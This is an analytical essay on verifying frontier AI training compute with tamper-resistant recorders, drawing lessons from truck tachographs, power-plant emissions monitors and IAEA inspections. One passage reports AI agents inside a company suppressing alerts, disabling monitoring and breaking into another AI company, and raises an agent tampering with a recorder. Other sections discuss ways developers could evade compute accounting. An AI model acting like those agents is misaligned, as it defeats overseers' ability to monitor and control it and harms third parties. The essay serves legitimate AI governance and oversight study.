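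An AI verifier can rerun a randomly chosen training step and compare the result, so a developer's false inputs would have to reproduce the right result. A truck inspector has no equivalent check, because nobody can repeat yesterday's journey. Researchers don't yet know how hard it would be for a determined cheat to find false inputs that pass. The prediction therefore seems sound for companies, but a government with influence over a chip factory might prefer to corrupt the recorder itself.

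### Vendors and technicians will be weak points

American vendors allegedly edited drivers' logs, European workshops miscalibrated tachographs, and a technician at Berkshire Power changed the monitors on his managers' orders. An AI recorder would also need people to install it, replace failed parts and update its software. If they worked for the developer, or for a contractor that depended on it, they would face the same pressure to tamper with the recorder.

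The supplier would have a conflict of interest too. Nvidia could build a recorder into its chips, but its sales depend on the companies it would be recording. A verifier could examine each chip design far more thoroughly than each electronic truck log, because only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, while the American list of truck logs has hundreds of devices. But with so few designs, a fault that the verifier missed would affect many more chips.

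Training recorders also have a weak point that recorders in trucks and power plants don't. An AI agent with a technician's permissions might interfere with the recorder even if no manager had told it to. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports on a lawsuit over OpenAI's agents breaking into another AI company in July. The complaint mentions OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The developer's agents, like its staff, should therefore have no access to the recorder's keys or settings.

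A verifier can't rely on employees to report a technician's tampering if they expect to lose their jobs for it. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policy on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for communicating with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and that fear could discourage reporting even if OpenAI's account is right.

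A wider range of cases supports this prediction than any of the other five. The small number of chipmakers reduces the risk from vendors but does little to reduce the risk from local technicians or agents.

### Missing records will need an unfavourable default

A regulator could adapt the American charge for missing emissions data by assuming that chips ran at full speed whenever they had no valid record. Suppose that 2% of the chip-hours are missing from the 90-day record of the cluster with 100,000 chips. The regulator would add

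0.02 × 100,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

to the developer's total. At the cluster's normal 40% of peak speed, those hours could have produced only 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, too little for a run at the European threshold. The developer would nevertheless have to account for an amount above it, and could do so by producing other reliable evidence of what the chips had done.

The developer would need valid records for about 98.7% of its chip-hours to keep the assumed amount below 10^25 FLOP, which should be achievable. If the recorders matched the IAEA's unattended equipment and lost records for only 0.1% of chip-hours, the assumed amount would be 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP for this cluster, and it would still be below 10^25 FLOP for a cluster ten times as large.

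The regulator would have to define "full speed" carefully, because the example uses one peak for both 8-bit and 16-bit operations. The 8-bit peak is often twice the 16-bit peak. If the regulator used the 16-bit peak, a developer running 8-bit operations at 60% of their peak could do more computation during the gap than the regulator had assumed.

Current AI laws have nothing like a power plant's emissions allowances, so a default would matter only if the rule attached a penalty or an inspection to the higher total. With either, this method should transfer well to limits on quantity. It would work badly for rules on content, because 42 minutes of forbidden fine-tuning is 0.03% of a 90-day record.

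### Outside evidence will catch more than seals

British inspectors found most tachograph tampering by noticing impossible journeys, and satellite images exposed nuclear sites in Iran where the IAEA had no seals. For AI, similar outside evidence could include chip sales, electricity supply, cloud invoices and statements from employees. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple and already tested in other fields. How well these methods worked would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were.

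Some of this work needs no permission from developers. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) recommends a public database based on one that the IAEA uses to collect news, research papers and social media posts. The IAEA's database gathers new material twice a day, and analysts check it by hand. A similar database might reveal a shipment of chips to a company that had declared no data centre.

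Computation can leave less evidence than a truck journey, especially if a developer spreads it across several locations. Ansari cites start-ups that trained models of up to 10 billion weights using computers on different continents. In one project, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which makes the network traffic harder to recognise. It is unclear whether this method can produce the most advanced models.

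The prediction is probably right for undeclared data centres and large undeclared runs. It is much less convincing for a small run inside a declared data centre, where most of the evidence belongs to the developer. Seals would still be useful there, because the verifier could not trust its own meter without them.

### A powerful operator may refuse openly

North Korea and Iran removed the IAEA's equipment in public. A government that expected AI to give it a military advantage could do the same. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could define such a refusal as a violation in itself, or that other states could treat it as a sign of a hidden violation. Either approach would prevent some arguments about what the refusal meant, but other governments would still have to agree on a response.

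A company normally has less freedom to refuse, because a court can order it to cooperate. It is more likely to negotiate over what inspectors may see, as OpenAI did with its evaluators. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would let the U.S. Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". A government might hesitate to use that power against a company it considered essential to its economy or armed forces.

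Governments have more leverage before the chips arrive, just as Watt did before he drew up an engine's plans. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. If a reliable recorder had existed, the department could have made it a condition of the licences.

Open refusal is therefore a serious possibility for governments and for companies with a government's protection. Other companies are less likely to refuse openly, at least while courts can impose penalties that matter to them.

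### What makes AI different

AI training takes place at far fewer sites than trucking, so a verifier could afford to keep inspectors at each one. Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock would require a staff of about ten, which would cost $3 million a year at $300,000 each. The 100,000 chips in the example would cost a thousand times as much, $3 billion at $30,000 each. With inspectors always present, managers could not restore the correct settings just before a test the way managers at Berkshire did.

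Inspectors on site can still fail if they have too much to read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company. He contrasts METR's team with the larger, rotating groups of examiners at big banks. Three researchers who investigated OpenAI after its agents' attack in July had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Inspectors who only had to guard a meter and count chips would have an easier job.

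A single breach could also earn a developer far more than extra hours earn a truck driver. Suppose an illegal training run would earn €1 billion for a developer with an annual turnover of €40 billion. The largest European fine would be €1.2 billion, so by the earlier deterrence formula, the fine alone would deter the run only if the chance of detection exceeded 83%. California's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). The state's attorney general refers to 80 known incidents. If a court counted each as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000. The state could argue for a higher count, and it also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices it alleges were dangerous, which could cost the company far more.

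Secrecy is a harder problem for AI developers than it was for truck operators. Anthropic describes its compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and a person with access to a model's weights could copy them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve whole reports. Some of the information a company wants to protect may be what an outsider needs to judge the risk. A meter that reports only a total would reveal much less, but it would also be less useful.

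### Nuclear comparisons and their critics

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compares three groups of agreements, covering the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and nuclear tests. The strongest monitoring system in each group had no known major failure, but earlier systems did fail. The IAEA at first concentrated on the facilities states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments strengthened the system after Iraq nearly developed a weapon despite inspections.

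Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of monitoring AI chips could become no harder than those nuclear inspectors have managed. Governments would need ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and should start with a limited system they can expand. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, so states might also agree to disclose their data centres. This is reasonable evidence that governments can give up some secrecy when they fear the alternative enough. But, as with the IAEA's metal seals, the record would not include undetected cheating.

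Krawec takes a narrower approach and looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. Of the three Krawec discusses in most detail, the public database scores high on feasibility, voluntary reporting scores medium, and a complete inventory of the hardware in each data centre scores low. The inventory scores low mainly because no international body can demand it, which is a serious obstacle for compute accounting.

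Krawec acknowledges that many people dismiss an "IAEA for AI" as unworkable because the technology, the means of enforcement and the role of states are different. Ansari describes a more specific objection from the sceptic Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing and that governing it would require controlling computing in general. This objection would be very strong if developers could train leading models on scattered, ordinary computers, but it is weaker while they still depend on thousands of specialised chips in large buildings.

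Nuclear material is also easier to track. Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are relatively rare and emit radiation, whereas an AI chip emits nothing that identifies a forbidden training run. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not changed much, but each year better methods reduce the computation needed for a given AI ability. A limit on computation would therefore need regular revision, because it could become outdated even if the computation were measured perfectly.

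The nuclear comparison is most useful for agreements between governments, where the operator can refuse and no court can compel it. For a company under domestic law, trucks and power plants are better comparisons. Ansari's modest lesson from the IAEA, that hardware should leave evidence of tampering even if it can't prevent it, applies in both settings.

### Which rules could a recorder enforce?

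A quantity limit is the easiest of the three kinds of training rule to enforce, particularly on rented compute. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud providers to warn when a customer approaches a limit, without reading the customer's data or code. Providers would have to share their totals to catch a customer that split its work among them. On owned compute, a regulator with a reliable inventory, its own meters and harsh defaults would probably catch a developer that greatly exceeded the limit. With current methods, it could easily miss an excess of a few per cent.

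Declaration rules are harder to enforce because the verifier has to show that nothing is missing from the declaration. A cloud provider can confirm that a customer used 10,000 chips for a month, so leaving out the whole run is risky for the customer, but the provider may not know whether the customer described the run honestly. A developer that owns its chips could hide the run as well as mislabel it. Resident inspectors and a chip inventory would make a large run difficult to hide, but compute accounting can't yet rule out a hidden run that uses 3% of a large cluster.

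Whether the developer owns or rents its chips matters less for content rules, because the verifier would need to examine code and data, rerun parts of the training and talk to staff either way. Renting could still help if the cloud provider stored cryptographic fingerprints of the developer's data and intermediate models, because the developer could not replace the fingerprints later. A developer with its own data centre would have to send the fingerprints to an outsider as training proceeded. The fingerprints would show only whether the files had changed, so an inspector would still have to check whether the developer had described the files truthfully.
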